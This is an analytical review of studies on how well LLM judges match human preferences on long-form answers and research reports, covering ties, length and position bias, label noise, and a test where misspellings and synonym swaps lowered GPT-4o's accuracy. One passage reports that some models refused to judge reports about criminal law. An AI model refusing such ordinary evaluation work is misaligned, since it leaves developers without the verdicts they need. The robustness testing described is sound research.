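In English, ROUGE's accuracy rises from 55.5 to 57.5 percent, which implies that about 3.5 percent of comparisons are ties. In Chinese, it rises from 49.7 to 53.8 percent, which implies about 7.6 percent. BERTScore and two reward models give similar results, so the share of ties is about 4 percent in English and 8 percent in Chinese. Even if GPT-4o had recognized every tie, its average accuracy would have risen only from 57.5 to about 63 percent.

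Fan and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the tied pairs and running the evaluators again:

| Evaluator | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 63.9 |
| o1-mini | 60.9 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o gained 6.4 points in the new run without ties, the most of any evaluator. Dropping the ties should have added only about three points, so some of the gain must come from rerunning the test. The judges' answers varied from run to run, and the second time they may also have had no tie option, which would have kept them from calling a tie where people saw a winner. The test was also easier, since random guessing now scored 50 percent instead of 47. Even so, the best average in this comparison, 65.8 percent, is 14 points below the human score on the harder version with ties. In most of the judges' errors, people preferred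 one answer and the judge picked the other.

### Human answers and model answers

Each pair contains two human answers, a human answer and a model's answer, or two models' answers. In English, the reward models were about equally accurate on all three kinds of pair, while the other evaluators were less accurate when a pair included a model's answer. In Chinese, every evaluator did much worse on pairs of two models' answers. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, 14.2 points.

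Fan and colleagues take this as further evidence that judges can't tell similar answers apart. Two chat models of about the same ability tend to produce similar answers, with the same obvious points in a similar order. But such pairs may be harder for people too, and the researchers don't compare the drop with human agreement on the same pairs. If the annotators also disagreed more often about these pairs, the labels would be less reliable and even a good judge would lose accuracy.

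The results also don't show how judges would handle answers from newer models. Those answers might contain fewer plain errors, so choosing the better one could depend on noticing a missing qualification or an example that doesn't fit. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest judge in the study and was five points more accurate than GPT-4o on average. Later judges may well do better, but they would also have to grade better answers.

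### Four kinds of error

Fan and colleagues read the explanations that judges gave for their verdicts and sorted nearly all the errors into four types:

- **Key points:** The judge fails to identify the key points or to separate them from one another.
- **Irrelevant or incorrect information:** The judge fails to discount details that are beside the point or false.
- **Contradiction:** The judge's reasoning contradicts itself or relies on invented facts.
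- **Format:** The judge's output doesn't have the required form, for example because it contains no verdict.

The first two types were the most common in DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, the two judges whose errors the researchers counted. The paper doesn't report how many errors they examined or whether a second person checked the classification. The second type also includes both accepting a false statement and giving credit for harmless background, so its size doesn't show how often auxiliary content caused the error.

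#### The manhunt

The paper's example of the second type is GPT-4o's verdict on a question about how the police track down a criminal during a manhunt. The reference gives four methods, and the two answers cover them about equally:

| Method in the reference | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the suspect among people he or she relies on | No | Yes, friends and family |
| Publicize the search and a photograph | Yes | No |
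| Use license plate scanners and traffic cameras | Partly, security cameras | No |
| Use social media to lure the suspect | No | Partly, recent posts and their locations |

Response 1 also mentions tracking dogs and the location of the suspect's phone. Response 2 adds roadblocks, credit card records and phone tracing. GPT-4o chose Response 1, which didn't match the human label. Fan and colleagues explain that the model gave too much weight to irrelevant or unimportant points.

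GPT-4o's explanation contains worse mistakes than that. It credits Response 1 with mentioning the suspect's connections, which appear only in Response 2. It also marks Response 2 down for mentioning credit cards, on the ground that the reference calls this method ineffective, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards. The case would fit at least as well under contradiction, the category that includes invented facts.

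The case is also weak evidence about filler, because tracking dogs and roadblocks are real ways to find a fugitive. They look irrelevant only because one Reddit user didn't list them. The two answers are so close in coverage that a person without the reference could reasonably choose either.

#### The swear words

The example of a key point error is more convincing. The question is why swear words exist and why saying them makes people feel better. According to the reference, some swear words began as offenses against religion, and others concern sex or bodily functions. English speakers came to regard many Germanic words as crude because the lower classes used them, while the upper classes preferred words from Latin and French. Swearing feels good mostly because breaking a taboo is exciting.

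According to Response 1, swear words express things polite language can't, they work partly by breaking a social rule, and medieval people were more offended by blasphemy than by words for sex or bodily functions. According to Response 2, class differences made some words taboo, as shown by the contrast between "pig" and "pork", and people feel strong when they swear because they have learned to think of the words as strong.

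GPT-4o again preferred Response 1, and the researchers marked the verdict as wrong. GPT-4o's main criticism of Response 2 was that it discusses class, whereas the reference centers on cultural and linguistic origins. But the reference also discusses class at some length. GPT-4o had overlooked this key point in the reference and treated it as a digression in Response 2. Response 2 also directly tries to explain why swearing feels good, which Response 1 never quite does.

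Response 1 matches the reference on religion and bodily functions, so the choice isn't obvious. GPT-4o's error is easier to see in its reasoning than in its verdict. An evaluation that records only verdicts couldn't distinguish this judgment from one in which the judge understood both answers but weighed them differently from the annotators.

### What the judges were told

The annotators and the judges had different instructions. The judge prompt makes the reference "the sole basis for judgment" and instructs the judge to decide which response is closer to it in content, with a brief analysis before the verdict. It doesn't include instructions to list the key points, check whether each is accurate, or consider whether additional material is useful.

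The prompt's criterion, "closer in content", differs slightly from the annotators' criterion. One answer may repeat the reference's background and examples while another makes the decisive point in different words. A judge that follows the prompt literally may prefer the first, which would be scored as an error against the label. The swear-word reference, for instance, includes an aside about how the US broadcasting regulator defines profanity. The prompt gives the judge no reason to treat that aside as less important than the explanation of why swearing feels good.

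Some of the gap between judges and people may therefore come from the prompt. Fan and colleagues didn't test a prompt containing the annotators' full instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown. The prompt can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o's remark about credit cards would be false under any prompt. When the researchers removed the request for an analysis, accuracy on the English pairs fell by 6.2 points for the smaller Qwen model and 6.0 for DeepSeek-V3, but by only 0.3 for GPT-4o. On the Chinese pairs, some judges got worse and others improved.

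### Judges disagree with one another

In English, the judges mostly didn't agree with one another, as they should have if their errors came only from unusual labels. Kappa was 0.055 between GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model, and −0.122 between DeepSeek-V3 and Auto-J. The highest value was 0.425, between GPT-4o and o1-mini.

Fan and colleagues conclude that no evaluation is stable across different evaluators. But a kappa near zero is less strange than it looks when the judges are often wrong. Suppose two judges have accuracies p and q, ties are rare, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the judges make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Since chance agreement is 0.5, the formula for kappa simplifies to

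kappa = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.617 and Qwen's of 0.635, the formula gives 0.06, almost exactly the reported value. The two judges behave as if each picked the better answer only somewhat more often than chance and their mistakes were unrelated. For GPT-4o and o1-mini the formula also gives 0.06, far below the reported 0.425, so these two must often make the same mistakes. This may be because both are OpenAI models, although DeepSeek-V3 agrees with each of them almost as much.

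The judges agreed with each other more in Chinese. Kappa between Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 was 0.533, but their accuracies imply a kappa of only about 0.2 with the human labels. The two judges share many tendencies that the annotators don't, so a developer who used both would often get the same wrong verdict from each.

### Missing verdicts and the effect of training

Some of a judge's errors may be missing verdicts, which lower accuracy as much as wrong ones. In the paper's example of a format error, GPT-4o listed the strengths and weaknesses of two answers about Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of numbers, but didn't choose one. It also wrongly said that the second answer never mentions orders of magnitude.

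The same failure to produce a readable verdict probably explains some extreme results at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least. When the temperature was lowered to 0 from the 1 used in the main experiments, o1-mini's accuracy in Chinese fell from 58.9 to 5.8 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's in English fell from 59.6 to 2.7 percent. Random guessing would be right almost half the time. A judge with readable verdicts could score 2.7 percent only by picking the worse answer nearly every time, which would require it to be very good at telling better answers from worse ones. Unreadable verdicts are much more likely. Fan and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning models need to explore more varied outputs. GPT-4o's average barely changed, from 57.5 to 57.9 percent, and Jahan and colleagues also found similar accuracy at both temperatures on their own dataset.

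A training experiment on the English pairs supports the same conclusion. The researchers first changed only the prompt for two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so that each model had to put its verdict between two markers. They then used test-time reinforcement learning, which needs no human labels. In this method, the model judges each pair 32 times and is rewarded when a verdict matches its most common one. The verdicts soon became identical, which left nothing to learn from, so the researchers added a technique that keeps the outputs more varied.

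| Version | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with reasoning | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| Structured prompt | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| With reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 68.2 |
| With more varied outputs in training | 66.5 | 68.6 |

The structured prompt added 10.1 points for the smaller model and 7.3 for the larger one, even though it gave no new guidance on what makes an answer good. Fan and colleagues attribute the gain to small models' difficulty in following instructions. A sizable part of the original shortfall therefore came from models failing to report their verdicts properly, at least in models of this size.

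Reinforcement learning and the added variety together brought a further 6.8 and 8.0 points. Training on a model's own majority verdict can make an inconsistent judge consistent, which helps on pairs where it is right more often than wrong. This training doesn't correct the model on pairs where it consistently prefers the worse answer. The researchers don't mention a separate set of test questions, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar ones. The trained 7-billion-parameter model was 68.6 percent accurate on the English pairs, better than GPT-5 with the ordinary prompt but almost 15 points below people.

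## Judges against human choices in the LFQA-HP-1M dataset

Jahan and colleagues presented LFQA-HP-1M at a conference on language resources in May 2026. The dataset contains 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions, and it is this large because they counted votes on internet forums as human preferences. The annotators of LFQA-E read both answers beside a reference before choosing, but nobody did this for most of the pairs in LFQA-HP-1M. An LLM judge sees the question and two answers, without a reference, and has to predict which answer people preferred.

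### From votes to labels

The pairs come from existing collections. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset supplied posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Chatbot Arena supplied comparisons by users who saw answers from two chatbots, and LFQA-Eval, the collection from the study by Xu and colleagues, supplied choices by experts and laypeople. Llama 4 then filtered out prompts that weren't long-form questions. On 100 hand-labeled prompts, 92 percent of those it accepted were long-form questions, but it wrongly rejected about 40 percent of the long-form questions.

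Chatbot Arena and LFQA-Eval together had only about 50,000 comparisons to offer, so votes must account for roughly 95 percent of the labels. Jahan and colleagues tested the judges on a more balanced sample:

| Source | Who chose | Pairs in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Voters | 2,039 |
| Stack Exchange | Voters | 1,536 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users and experts | 750 |
| LFQA-Eval | Half experts, half laypeople | 750 |

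Early comments collect more votes simply because they are visible for longer. To infer preferences from votes despite this, Stanford used a pair in the first version of its dataset only if the later comment had the higher score, meaning it won with less time to collect votes. But a score of 3 against 2 is enough, so a single vote can decide the label. Scores are also public, and a high score attracts further votes. Stanford warns in its description of the dataset that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

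Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) offer one check on how well votes reflect answer quality in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. They showed human raters the most upvoted and the worst-rated answer to the same Stack Exchange question. The raters preferred the most upvoted answer in 79.1 percent of 134 pairs. These pairs should be easy to judge, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower. Errors by voters don't explain all the disagreement, though. GPT-4 preferred the most upvoted answer in 94 percent of the same pairs, and some raters may have known less about the subject than the voters.

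### A weighted sum does about as well as GPT-4o

Jahan and colleagues compared three LLM judges with logistic regression, a much simpler method. The regression starts from nine scores for each answer, such as completeness and grammar. If d₁ to d₉ are the differences between the scores of answers A and B, and w₁ to w₉ are weights learned from human choices, then (leaving out any constant term)

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + … + w₉d₉))

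A positive weight means a higher score on that feature makes an answer more likely to win. The regression predicts a win for A when A's probability of winning is above one half.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Correct verdicts, out of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the sample | 66.3% | 905 |
| Logistic regression | 68.3% | 931 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% | 931 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% | 933 |
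| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 947 |
| GPT-4o with definitions of the nine features | 69.8% | 952 |

The total of 1,364 is an inference, because the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the test set. It assigns 15 percent of the 5,074 sampled pairs to testing, or 761, but later gives the size as 1,416. Neither size fits the results, so the actual split must have differed from the one described. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 761 or 1,416 gives GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 69.43 percent, but 947 out of 1,364 does. A total of 1,364 also reproduces every other accuracy in the table and matches the paper's error counts to within two.

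The evaluators that scored above ModernBERT are effectively tied. With 1,364 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. GPT-4o was right on only 16 more pairs than the regression, and the definitions added 5 more. When the researchers reran the judges at a higher temperature and took one verdict instead of the majority of three, GPT-4o fell to 68.2 percent and Gemini rose to 69.3 percent.

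Noisy labels may be holding all of them down. If a judge picks the truly better answer with probability q, and chance reverses a share e of the labels, then

measured accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If a fifth of the labels were reversed, a perfect judge would score 80 percent, and a judge that was right 82 percent of the time would score about 69 percent. The true share of reversed labels is unknown. Stanford trained models to predict the votes in its first dataset, and the best reached 72.8 percent.

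### What the regression says about how judges decide

The regression relies on language models for at least six of its nine inputs. A prompted language model scored the answers for coherence, fluency, relevance and completeness, and language models also helped to score factuality and detect examples. The formula that combines the inputs is easy to inspect, but it doesn't show why the language model gave an answer a 4 for completeness.

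Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that GPT-4o works like a weighted sum. Evaluators with 931 and 947 correct verdicts could agree on 38 to 99 percent of the pairs, depending on how many mistakes they share. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines where errors occur, and its subtitle describes the cheaper decision models as "wrong in the same places" as LLM judges, but it tested other models and tasks.

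The regression was also trained to predict people's choices, so its weights don't show how GPT-4o decides. To find that out, researchers would have to predict the judge's own verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression that does this for other judges, predicting each judge's overall verdicts from the scores it gave on separate criteria. Those scores explained 74 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1, so some judges' verdicts evidently have little to do with their own scores.

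GPT-4o may have gained so little from the nine definitions because it already considered these qualities, because it paid little attention to the definitions, or because the labels left little room for improvement. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The negative weight on relevance

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
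| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

The weights are only roughly comparable because the scales differ. An answer can gain four points on coherence but only one for using examples. The small weight on factuality is still notable and fits Stanford's warning about votes.

Taken literally, the last row means that relevance counts against an answer. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that scores a point higher on relevance has a 42 percent chance of winning. Jahan and colleagues suggest that overly detailed, wordy answers may score high on relevance but lose with human readers. They also suggest that relevance and grammar may hardly differ between the two answers in a pair. That could explain why the weight for grammar is near zero, but not why the weight for relevance is as large as −0.31.

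The prompt used to produce the relevance scores makes the first explanation less likely. It told the model to penalize redundant and excess information, so wordy answers should have scored low. They could still have scored high if the model didn't follow that instruction, which would be a clear case of an LLM judge failing to penalize auxiliary content. Comparing relevance scores with answer length would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

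A positive weight on the conciseness score is no evidence that people penalize repetition either. The score measures lexical density, the share of content words such as nouns and verbs, and repeating an entire paragraph leaves that share unchanged.

A more ordinary explanation is that the features overlap. The prompts for coherence, completeness and relevance all ask whether the answer covers the main points of the question. An answer that scores well on one will usually score well on the others, and a regression then has trouble dividing the credit. In the simplest case, a linear regression on two standardized features, the weight on the second is

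w₂ = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two features with people's choices, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose coherence has a correlation of 0.35 with people's choices, relevance has 0.25, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The weight on relevance is then (0.25 − 0.28) / 0.36, or −0.08, even though people in this example tend to prefer relevant answers. The regression has already given coherence the credit for what the two share.

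Correlations this high do occur between a judge's scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, raw scores on different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. If overlap caused the negative weight in LFQA-HP-1M, relevance should get a positive weight when it is the only feature. Jahan and colleagues don't report a regression on relevance alone. Until someone runs one, the −0.31 is weak evidence that people dislike wordy answers.

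### Did the judges prefer longer answers?

For the pairs on which a judge contradicted the human label, Jahan and colleagues counted how often it chose the longer answer:

| Judge | People chose shorter, judge chose longer | People chose longer, judge chose shorter | Judge chose longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 | 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 | 54% |

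The LFQA-HP-1M paper describes GPT-4o and Gemini as biased toward length and Llama 4 as nearly balanced. But the percentages behind these descriptions depend on how often people chose the shorter answer, because a judge can choose the longer answer by mistake only where people chose the shorter one. If people chose the shorter answer in 59 percent of all pairs, a judge with no length preference would produce GPT-4o's figures.

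*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) measures length bias as the judge's error rate on pairs where people chose the shorter answer minus its error rate on pairs where people chose the longer one. A positive result means the judge favors longer answers more than people do. On conversations with a chatbot, the difference was 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5.

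LFQA-HP-1M can't yield an exact value because the paper doesn't report how often people chose the longer answer. The possible values vary widely:

| Share of pairs where people chose the longer answer | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0 points | −7 points |
| 50% | +11 points | +5 points |
| 60% | +25 points | +18 points |

The bottom row may be closest to the truth for Stack Exchange. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6 percent of pairs from that site. At that rate, it would be wrong to call Llama 4 "nearly balanced". *WorldPM* (2025) reports that longer replies on Stack Exchange tend to get more votes, and suggests that the people who write them put in more effort. But neither result covers Reddit, and in the English part of LFQA-E, which uses Reddit questions, the shorter answer usually won.

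GPT-4o chose the longer answer on 77 more pairs than people did (248 − 171), or 5.6 percent of the test set. For Llama 4, the difference is 33 pairs, or 2.4 percent. Random error in the human votes could account for some of this. If people really prefer the longer answer in 60 percent of pairs and chance reverses a fifth of the labels, the longer answer wins only 56 percent of the labels. A judge that always picked the answer people really prefer would then appear to favor length by four points. GPT-4o probably does have some length preference here, but its size is unknown.

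Other comparisons with people have found smaller or opposite effects. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covered multilingual answers, both people and LLM judges leaned toward the longer answer, and people did so slightly more. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test on questions about code, subtracted human scores from LLM scores and found that length explained only 3 percent of the variation in the difference.

Jahan and colleagues conclude that their regression, unlike the LLM judges, is unaffected by answer length. They don't report its errors by length, and some of its inputs are LLM scores that could be higher for longer answers.

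### Verdicts that form a cycle

Testing whether a judge's preferences are transitive requires no labels, so noisy labels don't affect the result. If a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, the three verdicts are intransitive, and no ranking of the answers fits all three. Jahan and colleagues found such cycles at rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

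A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 2 of the 8 possible outcomes, or 25 percent. However, the paper excludes some cases as untestable. If it counts only cases where the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, the coin-flipping judge would complete a cycle half the time. All three judges produced cycles less often than that, but Gemini's rate is high for a judge about as accurate as GPT-4o.

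A judge that can't distinguish similar answers but still has to pick a winner is likely to produce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with a much smaller Llama model. Yet asking for reasoning before the verdict made pairwise judgments more accurate and less transitive, so accuracy and transitivity don't always go together. Always choosing the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, and so would any method that compares fixed scores, including the regression. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates to reduce cycles, with limited success.

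### Misspelled words

In the final experiment, Jahan and colleagues perturbed the answers in ways that should hardly matter. They used two programs that look for the words with the most influence on a model's prediction. TextFooler replaces those words with synonyms, while DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters in them. Both programs chose which words to change by attacking ModernBERT. TextFooler changed ModernBERT's verdict on 15.6 percent of the test pairs, and DeepWordBug changed it on 25 percent. They then gave the altered answers to GPT-4o.

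The synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.4 percent to about 67.6, a relative drop of 2.6 percent. The misspellings lowered it to about 62.0, a relative drop of 10.7 percent. The synonyms' effect, about 1.8 points, is not much larger than the 1.2-point change from rerunning GPT-4o at the higher temperature. The misspellings' effect, about 7.4 points, is far too large to attribute to variation between runs, and it occurred even though the program had selected words that mattered to a different model.

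Some of the drop may be reasonable. People labeled the original text, and a reader might well mark down an answer with misspelled words, especially if the other had none. The paper doesn't make clear whether the programs altered one answer in each pair or both. But the misspelled answers were still readable and made the same points, so a judge comparing explanations should have changed few of its verdicts.

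## Judging reports of several thousand words in LongJudgeBench

LFQA-E's answers are short compared with the research reports that LLM judges now have to grade. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that search many sources on their own and then write long reports with citations. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues presented LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on texts of this kind. Its texts average 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words. Average lengths in seven earlier judge benchmarks ranged from 94 to 446 tokens.

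### Six datasets and their human labels

LongJudgeBench combines five existing datasets with a new one, RealDeepResearch:

| Dataset | Texts | Average tokens | How people judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | Three experts scored each report |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | Two annotators scored each report, and a third stepped in after large disagreements |
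| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | Two experts ranked four surveys per topic, once for structure and once for content |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | At least two of three evaluators preferred the same text |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked solutions to problems | 3,053 | At least two annotators checked the final answer |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical reviews | 4,764 | Eight graduate students compared their insight |

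VerifyBench only requires the judge to decide whether a solution ends in the correct answer, while the other datasets require it to assess the quality of a whole text.

RealDeepResearch may have been labeled less carefully than the other sets. Annotators received about $2,260 in total for at least 1,280 readings, or at most $1.77 for a report of some 10,000 tokens. At the rate the medical students earned, about 100 yuan an hour, that pays for seven or eight minutes. The annotators assessed structure, presentation and bias and didn't have to check every fact. Their scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.76), but a few minutes is hardly enough time to find a gap in the argument late in a report.

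Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges. They ran one model both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight configurations. They tested each configuration without a rubric or reference, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both.

### Why 50 percent is the wrong baseline for most tasks

Average accuracy over all 32 combinations of judge and setting was 56.4 percent. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4 percent, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60 percent.

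Chen and colleagues describe the overall mean as only slightly above a random baseline of 50 percent. That baseline is right for the creative texts, where the labels contain no ties and the judge picks one of two texts. It doesn't fit the research reports. There, the verdict on each pair comes from two pointwise scores. Equal scores count as a tie, which is correct only if the human scores are equal too. If people tie on a share h of the pairs and a guessing judge ties on a share s, then

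expected accuracy = h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − s) / 2

If people never declare a tie and the judge gives equal scores on 30 percent of pairs, guessing on the rest would match people's choices on 35 percent of all pairs. The medical labels also allow ties. If there are any, a judge that always picks a winner would score somewhat below 50 percent by guessing. In VerifyBench, the score expected from guessing depends on how many of the solutions are correct.

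Average accuracy on RealDeepResearch was 44.6 percent, apparently worse than a coin flip, yet the judges' rankings correlated positively with the human ones in every combination. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a rubric and Qwen3-32B without one had the same rank correlation with people, 0.34, but their accuracies were 57.1 and 39.3 percent, probably because Qwen3-32B gave equal scores far more often.

Judges with a rubric came close to human performance on DeepResearch Bench. They averaged 70.8 percent, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4 percent of the time. The two figures may not be fully comparable, since the judges had to match the experts' average score, which is less noisy than one expert's. Still, there may be little room for improvement on that dataset.

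### Where rubrics and references help and hurt

These are the average accuracies of the eight configurations, in percent:

| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| SurGE, content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Creative texts | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
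| VerifyBench | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

References raise the overall average more than any other aid, from 53.3 to 58.7 percent. About three-quarters of that gain comes from VerifyBench, where a judge with the reference can just compare two final answers. On the research reports, surveys and medical reviews, references add only about two points on average.

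Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where they produced fewer equal scores and also raised the average rank correlation with human judgments from 0.37 to 0.49. On survey content and medical insight, however, rubrics lowered the accuracy of all eight configurations. A rubric can only help if its criteria reflect what the experts valued, and "insight" is hard to break down into criteria. This may explain the drop, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

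Adding a reference to a rubric sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3-Max judged survey structure with 80.1 percent accuracy with the rubric alone and 82.1 percent with the reference alone, but only 49.6 percent with both. The length of the input may have contributed, since the four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, before any reference or instructions. Some prompts exceeded a model's input limit, and some models refused to judge reports that dealt with criminal law. Chen and colleagues count both as errors, which is reasonable for a developer who needs a verdict, but these errors don't show how well a model judges what it reads.

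The survey results also strongly affect the comparison of judges. SurGE has only 41 topics but accounts for two of the seven columns in the average. Without help, GPT-5.2 averaged 46.1 percent and GLM-5.1 averaged 60.9, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from the surveys. With a rubric, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on only 20.3 percent of the content comparisons, and its rankings correlated negatively with theirs (−0.34). It evidently noticed differences between the surveys but tended to rank them in the opposite order from the experts. On VerifyBench without a reference, GPT-5.2 was the best judge, at 70.9 percent.

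### A chemistry report and a confusion about streaming

Chen and colleagues describe two reports that Qwen3-Max scored much higher than people did.

The first report answers a question about Gaussian, a program for quantum-chemistry calculations. The user wants to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst but doesn't know how the molecule is oriented, so the difficulty is choosing the field's direction. The report is about 12,000 tokens long and explains at length how to enter a field in Gaussian, how another program handles fields, and other general matters, but it devotes only a few sentences to the direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87.

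In the second case, the user asks how Anthropic implemented Streamable HTTP, a way for programs to exchange data piece by piece. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly explains a different feature, reply streaming in Anthropic's Messages API. The judge treated the two features as the same and scored the report 8.85, while people scored it 5.37.

The two errors have different causes. In the chemistry case, the question and the report contained everything needed to judge correctly, so a careful reader who knew little chemistry could have seen that the report gave the direction of the field only a few sentences. The streaming case required knowing that two similar-sounding technologies are distinct. A stricter instruction about irrelevant text wouldn't have helped there, because the judge had classified the text as relevant.

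The gaps between the judge's and the human scores are almost identical, 3.39 and 3.48 points. This could be because Qwen3-Max gives most reports around 9 and people give most around 6. In that case, these gaps are ordinary, and the judge might still have ranked each report below better ones. Ruling this out would require its scores for the other three reports on each question. Even then, the chemistry score could mean that the judge rewarded the general material or that it overestimated the few sentences on the main issue. Deleting the general material and scoring the report again would help distinguish these explanations. The two cases show what a serious error looks like, but not how often such errors occur or what causes them.

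The streaming question also appears in a later benchmark. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, describe two other reports on it. The better one is short and cites the official specification. The other is four times as long and takes its performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 chose the longer report and praised its diagrams, code, headings and performance figures. (The benchmark is supposed to pair reports whose lengths differ by at most 10 percent once links are removed, so either this pair slipped through or most of the longer report consists of links.)

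Liu and colleagues also classified 52 wrong judgments by three models and attributed 7.7 percent to the appeal of length or structure. In 63.5 percent, the judge relied on qualities that weren't in the rubric used to determine the correct label. These figures probably understate the effect of length, since the benchmark mostly pairs reports of similar length. The judges also compared the reports without the rubric and couldn't know which points it emphasized, so the errors in the larger category weren't purely oversights.

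### Does length itself make judging harder?

To see whether judges do worse on longer texts, Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by length and divided it into four equal groups. For pairs, they used the average length of the two texts. They then measured the accuracy of four of the stronger judges in each group, without giving them rubrics or references.

| Dataset | Accuracy from the shortest to the longest group |
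|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch, SurGE, VerifyBench | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | Peaks in the second group |
| Creative texts | Doesn't fall, and rises for some judges |
| Medical reviews | No clear pattern |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship between length and accuracy depends on the dataset. If length alone caused the errors, accuracy should fall as texts get longer in every dataset. A comparison across datasets also supports their conclusion. Without help, judges were 54.9 percent accurate on VerifyBench, which has about 3,000 tokens per text, and 54.8 percent on DeepResearch Bench, which has about 18,000.

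Even where accuracy falls, length may not be the cause. In SurGE, each topic has one survey from each of four sources, and their typical lengths are very different:

| Source of the survey | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| A simple system that retrieves papers and summarizes them | 2,156 |
| Human authors | 23,419 |
| A system that refines its draft repeatedly | 42,429 |
| AutoSurvey, a multi-step system | 47,028 |

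The length of a pair therefore depends mainly on which two sources it contains. A simple summary and a human survey average about 12,800 tokens, while the two elaborate systems average about 44,700. The shortest group must consist largely of comparisons with the simple system, and the longest group of comparisons between the two elaborate ones. If those two produce surveys of similar quality, that similarity would make the long pairs harder to judge regardless of their length.

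VerifyBench has a similar complication because hard problems tend to need long solutions. A judge without the correct answer must work out whether the solution is right, so accuracy would fall with length even if the judge had no trouble reading long texts.

Each quartile contains different texts, as did the length groups in the study by Xian and colleagues, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. The results still count against the claim that judges fail on research reports simply because the reports are long.

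### When the verdict depends on the order

Chen and colleagues ran each creative and medical pair in both orders, so they could count how often a judge chose by position, picking the first text both times or the second text both times. On the creative pairs, this happened in 10.6 percent of Kimi-K2.6's verdicts and 78.7 percent of GPT-4o-mini's.

When a judge has no tie option, a reversal usually means that it detected little difference between the texts, so their position was enough to decide the verdict. The human evaluators did see a difference in these pairs, because the dataset includes only pairs with a clear preference.

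Reversals have an exact effect on accuracy here, because a judge that reverses its verdict is right once and wrong once. If r is the share of reversed pairs and c the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then

accuracy = r / 2 + (1 − r) × c

Solving for c shows how good each judge is when it has a stable preference:

| Judge | Reversed pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
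| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
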